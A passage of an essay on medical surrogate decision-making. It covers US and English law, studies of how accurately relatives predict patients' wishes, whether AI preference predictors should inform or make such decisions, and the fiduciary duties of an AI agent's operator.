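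The fallback standard is more personal than its name suggests. In the drafters' examples, a surrogate should consider that a treatment visibly hurt the patient, or that it would stop her doing something she plainly enjoys. What a patient says after losing capacity can also count as a wish under substituted judgment, and the Act does not rank these wishes against earlier ones. Suppose Ana wrote last year that she wanted no more operations, and on Tuesday, confused, she asks for "the heart thing". Inés must decide which is the better guide. Ana's request might even revoke the written instruction, because a patient who cannot weigh the risks of a device may still be able to take back what she wrote.

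An AI agent adds to what a surrogate can reasonably find out. Without one, Inés might have asked Ana's sister and looked through a drawer. With one, she can search two years of messages in a minute, so a court could well expect her to do so. She might find a message Ana typed after a bad night on the ward, saying she would rather die than go back, but judges have been wary of remarks like that.

When running errands for Ana, the AI agent should follow her instructions first, and then her known habits, such as preferring mornings. It should rarely need the best-interests fallback, because it can ask Ana while she has capacity. If her answer conflicts with a pattern in her old messages, the agent should follow her answer.

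England has a single test. Anyone who decides for a person lacking capacity must act in that person's best interests, although a valid advance refusal of treatment binds doctors directly. As part of this test, section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act requires the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, especially written statements from when the person had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced the choice. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2020) describes UK law as combining the two standards.

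The difference matters when Inés knows what her mother wanted but thinks it a mistake. Under the American Act, she must still follow her mother's wish. In England, the wish carries a lot of weight, but other considerations can outweigh it. The two laws will usually lead to the same decision, since a treatment Ana would have hated is seldom good for her.

### How much proof courts demand

Neither standard fixes how sure a surrogate has to be. American courts faced that problem in disputes over life support.

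Karen Quinlan was comatose and on a respirator in New Jersey. Her father wanted it withdrawn, but her doctors declined. In *In Re Quinlan* (1976), the state's Supreme Court unanimously made him her guardian and let him choose her doctors. Those doctors could withdraw the respirator if her guardian and family agreed, and if the doctors and a hospital ethics committee saw no reasonable possibility of her returning to a "cognitive, sapient state". None of these conditions required proof of what Karen had wanted. The court also thought that having a judge confirm every such decision would be "impossibly cumbersome". The Center for Practical Bioethics' *Matter of Quinlan* summarizes the principle that the state's interest in preserving life weakens, and the patient's right of privacy grows, as treatment becomes more invasive and the prognosis worsens.

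Missouri required much stronger evidence of a patient's wishes. Nancy Cruzan lost control of her car there in January 1983 and never regained awareness, though medical experts thought she could live another thirty years. Her parents asked the hospital to stop feeding her through a tube. A trial judge agreed, noting that at 25 she had told a housemate she would not want to go on unless she could live "at least halfway normally". Missouri's Supreme Court found the remark unreliable and reversed the decision.

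In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990), five of the nine justices upheld Missouri's rule. They held that a state may require clear and convincing evidence of the patient's wishes before anyone withdraws life-sustaining treatment, and need not accept the family's judgment instead. The majority reasoned that stopping treatment by mistake is irreversible, whereas continuing it by mistake leaves a chance to correct the error. The obvious objection is that thirty years of unwanted treatment cannot be undone either, and the majority conceded that the rule might have frustrated wishes Cruzan had not fully expressed.

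The California Supreme Court's *Conservatorship of Wendland* (2001) concerned Robert Wendland, who was conscious but had severe brain damage from a 1993 crash. At his best he could throw and catch a ball and follow a two-step command, but he could not speak or eat. His wife, Rose, who later became his court-appointed conservator, authorized surgery three times to replace a dislodged feeding tube and refused the fourth time. A 20-member ethics committee unanimously backed her without speaking to Robert's mother or sister. The two women went to court to stop her.

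The evidence of Robert's wishes came from two conversations before the crash, one after his father-in-law's death and one after a bout of drinking. Rose and Robert's brother remembered him saying that he would not want to live like that, or asking them not to let it happen to him. His doctor had also questioned him using a board with "yes" and "no" buttons. Robert gave plausible answers about pain and therapy, but did not answer "Do you want to die?" The court required clear and convincing evidence that stopping the feeding matched either his wishes or his best interests, and found insufficient evidence of either. This was a strict reading, since Robert's daughter recalled him saying that he would not want to live if he could not feed himself or talk, which was close to his condition after the crash.

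Other courts have been similarly demanding about conscious patients. The California court describes a Wisconsin woman with Alzheimer's disease who had once said she would rather die of cancer than lose her mind. Wisconsin's Supreme Court found this statement insufficiently clear because she had said nothing about withdrawing treatment. After *Quinlan*, New Jersey's court required less evidence of a patient's wishes when the patient's unavoidable pain was more severe.

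A patient's messages to an AI agent would at least prevent arguments about what she said, but not about whether she meant it or had her present condition in mind.

California's rule applies only when a conservator wants to withdraw life-sustaining treatment from a conscious patient who left no formal instructions and named no one to decide for them. Ana named Inés, so Inés would not have to meet it. The law gives a surrogate more latitude when the patient chose her, but research gives little support to the idea that chosen surrogates know the patient's wishes better than other surrogates do.

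### How often surrogates predict correctly

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review, is the main source of evidence. It pooled 16 studies with 151 hypothetical scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired responses. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, nor was accuracy higher among surrogates who had already discussed treatment with the patient.

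*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes how researchers test surrogates' accuracy. They described a situation to someone who could still decide, asked which treatment that person would want, and separately asked the surrogate to predict the answer. In one scenario, they asked whether doctors should try to revive a patient whose heart stops after months in a coma on a breathing machine, following a stroke, with little chance of waking. More than 90 percent of the scenarios involved treatment needed to save or sustain life. Handing the decision to doctors would not obviously help, since several studies found that they predicted patients' wishes less accurately than surrogates did.

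Accuracy also depended on the state of health in the scenario. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* (Bravo, Arcand and colleagues, 2012) reports that the surrogates in the review were right 79 percent of the time when the scenario involved the patient's current health, but only 58 percent of the time when it involved dementia. The dementia figure matters more, because a patient in her current health can usually speak for herself.

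A later review of dementia research, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024), found a slightly higher figure. It covered 34 articles and calculated a median accuracy of 71 percent, with about half of the studies between 64 and 75 percent. The lowest and highest results, 33 and 100 percent, both came from one trial with 14 pairs. One included study found spouses more accurate than adult children, and another found wives more accurate than husbands (70 against 59 percent when the scenario was Alzheimer's disease). Relatives also tended to underestimate how much the patient's values mattered to the patient. In one study they did so on 16 of 24 items, including items they had correctly identified as important.

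### Why 96 percent agreement can mean little

Percentages like these are hard to interpret without knowing how often a guess would have been right. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in a study also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, give a clear example. They interviewed 200 emergency-department patients in Michigan, none of whom had come in with a stroke, and the companions whom those patients would want to decide for them. In the first scenario, the patient has a stroke and can have a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. The answers, as percentages of all pairs, were:

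| | Patient wants the drug | Patient refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Surrogate says yes** | 95.5 | 2 |
| **Surrogate says no** | 2 | 0.5 |

The pairs agreed in 95.5 + 0.5 = 96 percent of cases. But nearly everybody wanted the drug, so most pairs would have agreed even if the hospital had matched patients with strangers. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

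To calculate it, start with how often each group said yes. For patients and for surrogates alike, this was 95.5 + 2 = 97.5 percent. Two unconnected people answering at those rates would both say yes with probability 0.975 × 0.975, and both say no with probability 0.025 × 0.025. Together that makes about 0.951. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance:

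(0.960 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

Five patients refused the drug, and their surrogates predicted this for only one of them. A surrogate who knew nothing about the patient and always said yes would have been right 97.5 percent of the time, more often than the real surrogates were.

Kappa can also be misleading. Bryant and colleagues warn that it understates agreement when almost everyone gives the same answer, and an alternative measure they calculated came to 0.96. With only five refusals, kappa is also very unstable, and it would have risen to about 0.35 if one more surrogate had correctly predicted a refusal. The study therefore can't establish how well the surrogates knew their patients, because the question was easy to answer correctly without that knowledge. Such knowledge matters most for the few patients who want something unusual.

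On a harder question, whether to take the standard drug or join a clinical trial that would shift patients toward whichever treatment was doing better, patients split almost evenly. Agreement between surrogates and patients fell to 49 percent and kappa to −0.02, about what tossing a coin would give. The surrogates' average certainty, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell only from 8.4 to 7.5, so a cardiologist who asks Inés how sure she is will learn little about whether she is right.

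The 68 percent in the 2006 review is also raw agreement, so it has the same uncertainty. Shalowitz and colleagues later looked at a subset of the scenarios, many of them about familiar situations such as a coma, and found that surrogates scored 78.4 percent on those. The 68 percent therefore depends a good deal on what the researchers chose to ask.

### Whether talking about it helps

Some later evidence suggests that surrogates predict patients' wishes better when patients have told them what they want. Clayton and colleagues count five articles in which planning or discussion was associated with better predictions. In one of these, a study of 300 patient-surrogate pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high if the patient had discussed end-of-life care in detail with the surrogate. But a survey of 2,750 couples in the same review found that discussion made spouses less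 uncertain but did not make them wrong less often.

People who talk about dying may differ from people who don't, so randomized trials are a better test. Bravo and colleagues describe five, with mixed results:

- One trial had patients fill in an advance directive with the surrogate present and explain their choices. Predictions did not improve, and the investigators called this an "unequivocal demonstration" that such discussion is ineffective. Bravo and colleagues reply that a single short session was too weak a test.
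- Another trial, with 60 pairs, found no significant difference in 27 of its 30 treatment decisions. Clayton and colleagues nevertheless count it among the studies where discussion helped.
- A workbook and a counseling session for patients did not make their surrogates better at predicting treatment choices, but nobody had required the surrogates to take part.
- A small trial with a trained facilitator found better agreement two months later, although the difference was not statistically significant.
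- In the most successful trial, 171 pairs took part. Surrogates who attended two sessions with a nurse together with the patient were right 84.5 percent of the time, against 50.3 and 58.3 percent in the other two groups.

The nurse in the last trial had encouraged the pairs to talk through different medical scenarios, and the questionnaire then asked about treatment choices, so some of the improvement may be people remembering answers they had just heard. The approach also doesn't work for everybody. In *Nurse-led advance care planning with older people who have end-stage kidney disease*, only three of the ten surrogates who took full part moved closer to the patient's views.

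Most likely, a passing remark does little, while several guided conversations about specific situations help some families. Many families have had neither. Bravo and colleagues cite a study in which over 70 percent of relatives of people with advanced dementia did not know the patient's preferences for care. Nearly two thirds of those who had never discussed the subject wished they had.

### Their own wishes, their grief, and patients with nobody

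Some of the mistakes surrogates make tend to favor treatment. Batteux and colleagues asked 12 older British couples about treatments with varying chances of success, where failure meant death, being bedbound or losing awareness. People accepted treatment for their partner at a chance of success about nine percentage points lower than they would accept for themselves. In interviews they overwhelmingly said they meant to follow their partner's wishes, but some relied on what they would choose for themselves when they were unsure what their partner wanted.

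These are two different biases. Someone who only projected their own wishes would accept the same odds for both people, so the extra treatment must have another source. In the interviews, people said they wanted to give their partner a better chance of living. With only 12 couples, the size of the effect is uncertain. In the Michigan study, though, when surrogates and patients disagreed about joining a conventional clinical trial, usually the patient wanted to join and the surrogate refused. Caution might explain both results, since keeping someone alive and sticking to the standard drug are both easy to defend afterwards.

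Hope also affects how surrogates understand what doctors tell them. MDedge's *Surrogates' Emotions Influence Decisions Made for Critically Ill* reports research by Zier and colleagues in which surrogates systematically interpreted prognoses too optimistically. Some said that doctors can never predict survival accurately, but the researchers pointed out that distrust alone would produce errors in both directions.

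The same thing may happen with the "nonverbal expressions" that the American Act weighs so heavily. In one study described in the systematic review *Reconstruction of patients' treatment preferences in disorders of consciousness*, most surrogates inferred a will to live from the patient's behavior, though nobody could check whether they were right.

Deciding can also harm the surrogate. *The Effect on Surrogates of Making Treatment Decisions for Others* (Wendler and Rid, 2011) reviewed 40 studies covering 2,854 surrogates. Surrogates often suffer emotionally for months and sometimes for years, according to HealthDay's summary of the review, *Proxy Decision Makers May Have Lasting Emotional Burden*. Some of that is grief they would feel no matter who decided.

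Some patients have no relative or friend to decide for them. In California, a county's public guardian may then take over, usually without having known the patient. According to Santa Clara University's account of these publicly conserved patients, each of the state's 58 counties runs its own system and reads the law somewhat differently, and there is disagreement about how far *Wendland* applies. Substituted judgment is often impossible for these patients because nobody remembers anything they said. Requiring clear and convincing proof of their wishes is then nearly the same as requiring that treatment continue.

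### The limits of hypothetical scenarios

Researchers use imagined situations because, as Shalowitz and colleagues note, no one can find out what an incapacitated patient wants. They suspect that surrogates do worse in real cases, where the medical facts are more complicated and the surrogate is frightened and sad. But some may do better. Inés could question the cardiologist, call her aunt and watch how her mother reacts to the ward, while the people in the Michigan study had to choose on the spot and could not answer "undecided".

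The patient's own answer is also an uncertain measure. Many of the kidney patients could talk about treatment in broad terms but could not say what they would want in a specific hypothetical case. People also change their minds, sometimes after living with the condition they feared. If Ana would answer differently next spring, Inés cannot match both answers, so no one could get a perfect score. Clayton and colleagues include a study in which patients with dementia and their relatives agreed slightly less about care each year, by 2.76 points on a scale from 50 to 110. We cannot tell from this figure whose views changed.

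A correct prediction also doesn't ensure that the patient gets the right care. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in the medical record agreed with the patient's stated preferences only 30.2 percent of the time. Those patients had said what they wanted, so a better prediction would not have helped them.

### Patients who want their relatives to have leeway

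Many patients don't seem to want their surrogates to match their choices exactly, and for them a wrong prediction isn't a failure. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* pooled four studies of people with Ana's illness and estimated that 53.7 percent preferred their surrogates to make decisions for them. The margin of error ran from 17 to 90 percent because one study reported 2 percent and the others all reported more than 57. Without that study, the estimate was 71 percent (52 to 91). Eight of 17 patients in the kidney study were also content to let their family and the medical staff decide in their best interests.

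These figures need care, because a patient who wants her daughter to decide may not want to be overruled. Some of these patients may have assumed that their daughters would choose as they would. But patients can have good reasons for giving leeway. Ana may trust Inés to deal with unforeseen circumstances, or may want to spare her the guilt of following an instruction to the letter. She may also care more about who decides than about the decision itself, which would explain why someone might name a daughter who predicts her wishes no better than anyone else.

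Surrogates also claim leeway for themselves. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions as surrogates. Most supported the idea of a statistical tool to estimate what a patient would want, but a major theme was that surrogates, and not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. Five said they had decided by the patient's best interests instead of substituted judgment. Under the American Act, that would be a breach if they knew what the patient wanted, unless the patient had given them leeway to depart from it, and a surrogate's belief that she has leeway is not evidence that the patient gave it.

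Ana can remove the doubt by writing down how much leeway Inés has. The Act requires Inés to follow Ana's wishes, which arguably include a wish that Inés use her own judgment. Ana might make some instructions firm, such as no breathing machine if she will never wake up, and say that her remarks about heart devices are only a guide. An AI agent that later gathers Ana's views for Inés should quote the sentence about leeway next to the treatment preferences, so that Inés doesn't mistake an old remark about defibrillators for an order.

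## Whether better prediction would justify giving an AI the decision

If relatives are wrong about a third of the time and software could do better, it may seem that the software should choose. The argument runs as follows:

1. A surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen.
2. Surrogates often fail to do this.
3. An AI could predict the patient's choice more accurately.
4. So the AI should decide, or the surrogate should at least hear its prediction.

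*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that this is the right decision to make. Software can help only with the factual question, and the moral claim is weaker for patients who want their surrogate to have leeway. The conclusion that the AI should decide also requires a further premise, that whoever predicts best should make the decision. Most of the dispute is about this premise, which matters only if AI does predict better.

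### From a rule of thumb to a model of one patient

The earliest predictor was a simple rule that Shalowitz and colleagues built in 2007 from surveys, including one in which 75 percent of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 percent chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. It used no information about the patient except the prognosis. It matched patients' answers in 78.5 percent of cases, while surrogates judging the same scenarios were right in 78.4 percent.

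So relatives who had known the patient for decades did no better than a rule that ignored who the patient was. However, the researchers had left out health states the surveys did not cover, so many of the scenarios were familiar and most people agree on them. The rule was also bound to be wrong about anyone who disagreed with the majority.

Annette Rid and David Wendler made a fuller proposal in 2014. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026), researchers would ask a large number of people what treatment they would want in various situations, and record their age, religion, education, health and general values. A statistical model would find which characteristics go with which choices, then estimate the probability that a particular patient would accept a treatment. Lamanna and Byrne later suggested an "autonomy algorithm" that would also use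 health records and social media activity.

Critics objected that such a tool treats patients as members of groups. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a large language model further on one person's emails, blog posts, medical records and questionnaire answers. This fine-tuning shifts the model's output towards the patterns in that person's texts while keeping its general command of language. Developers can give a source more weight by training the model on it more times, so Ana's answers to a medical questionnaire could count for more than her shopping history. A doctor could then ask the model what Ana would want, how certain she would be, and how much she would want Inés involved.

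### How well AI has predicted so far

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), a Swiss study, is the closest thing to a direct comparison of AI and human surrogates. It used survey data from 1,811 people to predict whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in a health record, and a third added more detail about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6 percent.

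*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) studied 667 people from the same Swiss survey and found that 63.3 percent wanted CPR. A program that always answered "yes" would therefore have been right about 63 percent of the time. Machine learning improved on that baseline by roughly seven points, though this is approximate because the two samples differ. The partners may also have been at a disadvantage, because the questionnaire let them answer "don't know". But they were overconfident. More than 80 percent of respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes rather or very well, while only 35 to 81 percent gave the right answer, depending on the question.

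The answers that the models learned to predict may also be unreliable. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, based on the same survey, reports that only 9.3 percent of respondents correctly estimated a 70-year-old's chance of leaving the hospital alive after receiving CPR outside it. People who overestimated the chances were more likely to want CPR, so a model trained on their answers learns to predict preferences that partly reflect this mistake. Inés could ask what her mother would have said if a doctor had told her the real odds, which is closer to what substituted judgment requires.

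A smaller study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), asked 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, to train a prototype called ACPAgent to speak for them. Participants said what mattered to them in daily life, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then said whether they would want CPR in each of five scenarios about a person with cancer, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. ACPAgent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. "Training" meant adding a participant's preferences, latest choice and feedback to the model's instructions, without fine-tuning.

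After seeing ACPAgent's 75 recommendations, participants agreed with 65 of them, or 86.7 percent. But ACPAgent matched the choice they had made beforehand in only 56 cases, or about 75 percent. In the other nine of those 65 cases, it recommended the opposite of what the participant had chosen, and the participant then accepted its answer.

A crude rule of saying yes to CPR in the two scenarios with the better outlook and no in the other three would have matched 53 of the 75 choices, three fewer than ACPAgent. The rule was chosen with hindsight, but with so few people, a difference of three decisions could easily be luck. The study also did not include predictions of the same choices by spouses or children, so it cannot show whether ACPAgent would do better than a human surrogate.

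Predicting a wish is one problem, and acting on a wish that the patient has stated is another. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four language models one cancer case and one heart case, first with no stated preferences and then with each of 12 statements, such as that quality of life matters more than length. Each model rated how aggressive its own recommendation was, from 1 to 5. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13 to 27 percent of the largest possible shift. (The paper also gives 3 to 7 percent, which does not fit its own index.)

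With no preferences stated, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 2.0. This difference between models was larger than the difference the patient's values usually made.

A small shift can be correct, since chest pain may need urgent tests whatever the patient thinks of natural remedies. Gemini 3 Pro's result is harder to justify, because it moved in the expected direction in only 62.5 percent of the trials that had an expected direction. But Basu used two cases, ran each trial once and relied on the models' own ratings, and newer models may do better. Inés should not take "I have considered your mother's values" as evidence that those values changed the recommendation. She could test this by asking again with the opposite values.

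No comparable test exists yet for a model fine-tuned on one person. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), written by supporters of the proposal, reports that they had not finished and formally tested a prototype. It suggests comparing predictions with what people say shortly before they lose capacity and, where possible, after they recover. Comparisons after recovery leave out everyone who dies. Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad of the University of Washington faces the same limitation in a project using patient data from Harborview, a Seattle hospital. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, the project eventually aims to be right about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as relatives are now.

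It is plausible, then, that AI can predict better than surrogates. But the best direct evidence concerns a single yes-or-no question in one country.

### Whether a personalized predictor adds anything

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a fine-tuned predictor fails whether or not the patient left relevant evidence. Suppose Ana once wrote to her sister, "I'd never let them put a machine in my chest." Inés could read the message. A model fine-tuned on it would be less useful than the message, because it would learn from the words but lose the date, the recipient and any sign that Ana was joking. If Ana never wrote anything relevant, the model would still produce an answer, possibly in her style, from patterns in other people's writing. Inés could not tell that the answer was based on nothing Ana had said.

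Marchegiani proposes a "Patient Preference Retriever" instead. It would search the patient's messages and records for relevant statements and sort them into those for and against the treatment. It would show each one word for word, with its date, source and context. The family and the doctors would decide what the statements mean.

The 2026 defence appeared a month before Marchegiani's paper, so it does not answer this argument directly. It argues more generally that no method can establish for certain what an incapacitated patient wanted, so researchers should compare the available methods. Earp and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a language model, given interviews with people, predicted a wide range of their attitudes with about 85 percent accuracy. Marchegiani replies that this model was given the interview transcript as part of its instructions. That resembles retrieval more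 than fine-tuning, and years of emails might not fit into a model's instructions.

The dilemma is less convincing for patients who left many weak hints. Ana may never have mentioned defibrillators, but she may have stopped a drug because it made her dizzy, traveled against advice and complained about being fussed over. No single message shows whether she would want a defibrillator, but together they might suggest an answer. Marchegiani could object that any link between disliking fuss and refusing a device comes from data about other people. But Inés would also rely on her general sense of what such people tend to want, and few would say this disqualifies her.

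Retrieval still has a clear advantage, because Inés can check a quotation but not how a fine-tuned model reached its answer. Retrieval can also influence her, though, since the software chooses which twenty messages out of thousands she sees. A fair trial would give some surrogates the quotations, some the prediction and some neither, and compare how often each group was right.

Earp and colleagues report a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that avoids much of the problem. The predictor could draft an advance directive while Ana is well, and she could correct it. If she changed the draft's refusal of a defibrillator to "yes, unless I have dementia", Inés would have Ana's own instruction, and nobody would need the prediction.

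### A prediction is not the patient's own choice

Funer and Hempeler explain why an instruction of that kind would carry more weight than even an accurate prediction. Drawing on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, they argue that a patient who signs an advance directive is making a decision as well as giving evidence of a preference. A predictor only estimates what the patient would have decided.

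This is a good reason to put Ana's written instructions first, but it does not favor Inés over the software, since her guess is not Ana's choice either. Inés's advantage is that Ana chose her. Granting the power of attorney was an act of self-determination, and it would remain one even if Inés predicted poorly. A default surrogate lacks this advantage because a statute selects her.

Some critics add that the decision should rest on reasons the patient would recognize. One participant in the ACPAgent study, whose husband had died, chose CPR in most scenarios although she knew it is not very effective. She wanted her children to know that they had tried. A predictor could match her answers while modeling her as someone who wants to live as long as possible, but it would then probably be wrong about a treatment her children would never hear about. So a tool that misses a patient's reasons can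 also make wrong predictions in situations that differ from its data. A personalized predictor might pick up such a reason, but only if the patient had written it down.

### Missing wishes and unequal errors

Ahmad (2025) points out in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* that medical records often contain less about what marginalized patients want. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which Ahmad attributes to historical mistrust and cultural differences. A model trained on those orders cannot distinguish between these causes. Forcing it to recommend such orders equally often for every group would not help, because it would override real differences in what people want.

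Ahmad expects models based on one patient's own data to do much better. That may be true for people who write a lot. But a patient who speaks one language at home and another with doctors, or who prefers talking to typing, may leave a model almost nothing to learn from. In that case, a daughter who has heard her talk for fifty years has most of the evidence about what she would want.

Accuracy figures also count every mistake equally. Suppose one predictor makes 30 mistakes in 100 cases, 28 of them recommending CPR for people who did not want it and two denying it to people who did. Another makes 25 mistakes, but 15 of them deny CPR to people who wanted it. The second is more accurate, yet 13 more people would go without resuscitation they wanted. Ahmad suggests penalizing that mistake more heavily when training the model, because it can be irreversible, while doctors or relatives can still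 review a decision to treat. The US Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Cruzan*. Both approaches have the drawback that more patients would receive treatment they would have refused.

### The family's place, and deference to the machine

Even Shalowitz and colleagues, who invented the 2007 rule, did not think that accuracy alone settles who should decide. They listed three other considerations: respect for the family, the effect on the family, and the patient's own wishes about who decides. They did not know whether deciding helps relatives come to terms with what has happened or only adds to their distress, and the effect may differ from family to family.

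People seem to welcome a predictor as an aid. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9 percent would want a predictor included in the process if an accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2 percent would not. Most of the surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* also liked the idea, though a major worry was that someone might use the tools to deny expensive care. Neither result shows that people want a predictor to replace the family, since a patient who wants her daughter to hear a prediction may be appalled at the thought of a computer overruling her daughter.

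An aid can in effect make the decision if the surrogate always follows it. The nine reversals in the ACPAgent study may have come from genuine reflection. One participant said the tool gave her words for what she was feeling, and another felt that it was training her to plan her care properly. But those participants were deciding for themselves and could reject words that did not fit. Inés would be deciding for someone who cannot object, probably while frightened and short of sleep. She would find the model even harder to disagree with if it wrote like her mother.

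Inés could write down her own view before seeing the prediction. The software should give a probability and show beside it how many people in general would make the same choice, so that she can see whether the prediction reflects anything particular about Ana. Someone should also ask the question in several wordings. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin points out that politeness or word choice can change a model's answer, and Earp and colleagues accept that this needs systematic testing. If the prediction changes with the phrasing, Inés should give it little weight.

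### Evidence, tie-breaker or decision-maker

An AI's prediction can be useful evidence even if the AI is no more accurate than Inés. Suppose each is right 70 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right in 49 percent of cases (0.7 × 0.7) and both are wrong in 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3), so they agree in 58 percent. When they agree, they are right about 84 percent of the time (49/58). When they disagree, Inés has a reason to reread her mother's messages or ask whether the decision can wait. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because both are likely to be wrong about the same unusual patients. But consulting the AI is still justified if surrogates are often wrong and the prediction adds something they do not already know.

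An AI used as a tie-breaker would have to be accurate in the hardest cases. Earp and colleagues open with the case of a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted. A predictor that is right 75 percent of the time overall may be right mainly in easy cases, and no better than chance when the evidence conflicts enough to divide a family. Nobody has tested predictors on such disputes.

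It also matters who agreed to let the AI break the tie. Three sisters with equal authority might all accept its prediction to avoid outvoting one another, and the decision would still be theirs, which it would not be if a hospital imposed the prediction on them.

Rid and Wendler's proposal, as Funer and Hempeler describe it, included two stronger uses of the prediction. As a "weak default", the prediction would stand unless the surrogate objected. As a "strong default", it would stand unless there were compelling reasons to think it contradicted the patient's values. If an exhausted surrogate never objects, the machine in effect makes the decision even under the weak default.

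Making the AI the decision-maker requires every premise in the argument, plus the premise that whoever best predicts the patient's wishes should decide. Nobody applies that premise to people. If Ana's neighbor scored 90 percent on a questionnaire about Ana's wishes and Inés scored 68, Inés would still be Ana's health-care agent. Inés can also question the cardiologist, notice that her mother is in pain and answer for the choice afterwards, none of which a prediction can do.

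This reply would be weaker if software were much more accurate than relatives. If software were right 95 percent of the time and relatives 68 percent, leaving the decision to relatives would give 27 more patients in every hundred something they would not have chosen. A surrogate would then need a very good reason to ignore the prediction. A seven-point improvement over always saying "yes" to CPR is far too small to create such a duty.

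### A patient with no surrogate who asked for the AI

The case for letting an AI decide is strongest for someone like Victor, a hypothetical man of 80 with no family or close friends. While he still has capacity, he writes that he wants his doctors to follow a predictor trained on his letters and medical records if he can no longer choose. He cannot appoint the predictor as his health-care agent, because the law requires an agent to be an individual.

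Most of the objections about families do not apply to Victor. He has also said how he wants others to make his decisions, so following the prediction respects a choice he actually made. The alternative is a guardian or doctor who has never talked with him. His position is not so rare, since six of the 15 people in the ACPAgent study could not name anyone they trusted to act for them. One participant said that a decision by the AI would be "better than no decision".

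In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues raised the possibility of letting people use their advance directives to choose a predictor over a surrogate. According to Funer and Hempeler, a later proposal would give an algorithm authority to decide whenever a patient has no legally authorized surrogate. That goes too far for patients who never asked for it, because they may dislike the idea as much as Victor likes it, and we can't tell from their silence whether they do.

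Even for Victor, a human should make the final decision and treat the prediction as a strong default. Someone has to check that the question put to the software describes his actual condition, and that he has not said something different since making his request. Because wrongly withholding treatment may be irreversible, a prediction of 55 percent should not be enough to stop treatment. His request covered a particular tool, so if the company has replaced the underlying model since he signed, the doctors should find out whether the new one gives the same answers before relying on it.

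Victor can make this easier by testing the predictor while he is well. He could ask it what he would choose in twenty situations, correct the answers he disagrees with and sign the corrected set. His doctors would then have his own instructions for those situations and need predictions only for the rest. They could also judge the predictor's accuracy for him better from how often he corrected it than from any average over other people.

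## What loyalty and care an AI agent's operator should owe the patient

Inés owes her mother, Ana, duties that do not depend on how well she predicts Ana's wishes. Even if she always predicted them correctly, she could still take a commission for sending Ana to a particular clinic, which fiduciary duties forbid. These duties apply to people who hold power over someone else's affairs, because the other person often cannot check how they use it.

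Under section 17(a) of the Uniform Law Commission's Act, a health-care agent or default surrogate has a fiduciary duty when "exercising or purporting to exercise" a surrogate's power. Because of the word "purporting", the duty would apply to Inés if she told the hospital she was in charge before anyone had found that Ana lacked capacity. It would not apply to an operator whose software did the same, because the duty does not bind companies. Whether the operator owes Ana a similar duty depends on agency law, its contract with her, or new legislation.

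### The duties one at a time

Loyalty means acting for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. Kolt lists four things that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* forbids: taking a material benefit from the principal's transactions, supporting the other side in them, competing with the principal, and using the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes. An operator that earns a fee when its AI agent books Ana a new cardiologist would break the first rule unless she had agreed to the fee. The comment to the Uniform Law Commission's Act also requires surrogates to put the patient's wishes and interests ahead of their own. However badly Inés wants her mother to have the defibrillator, she must refuse it if Ana would have refused it.

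The comment defines care as "reasonable care, diligence, and prudence". An AI agent that requests a refill from an outdated medication list has been careless even if nobody profits from the mistake. Kolt thinks AI agents often fail because they lack competence, whereas the classic worry about human agents is their motives. Care may therefore matter to Ana more often than loyalty. The standard of care for software is less clear. Few people would blame a human assistant for booking an eye test without reading the whole chart, but that omission is harder to excuse when software can check the chart for conflicts in a second.

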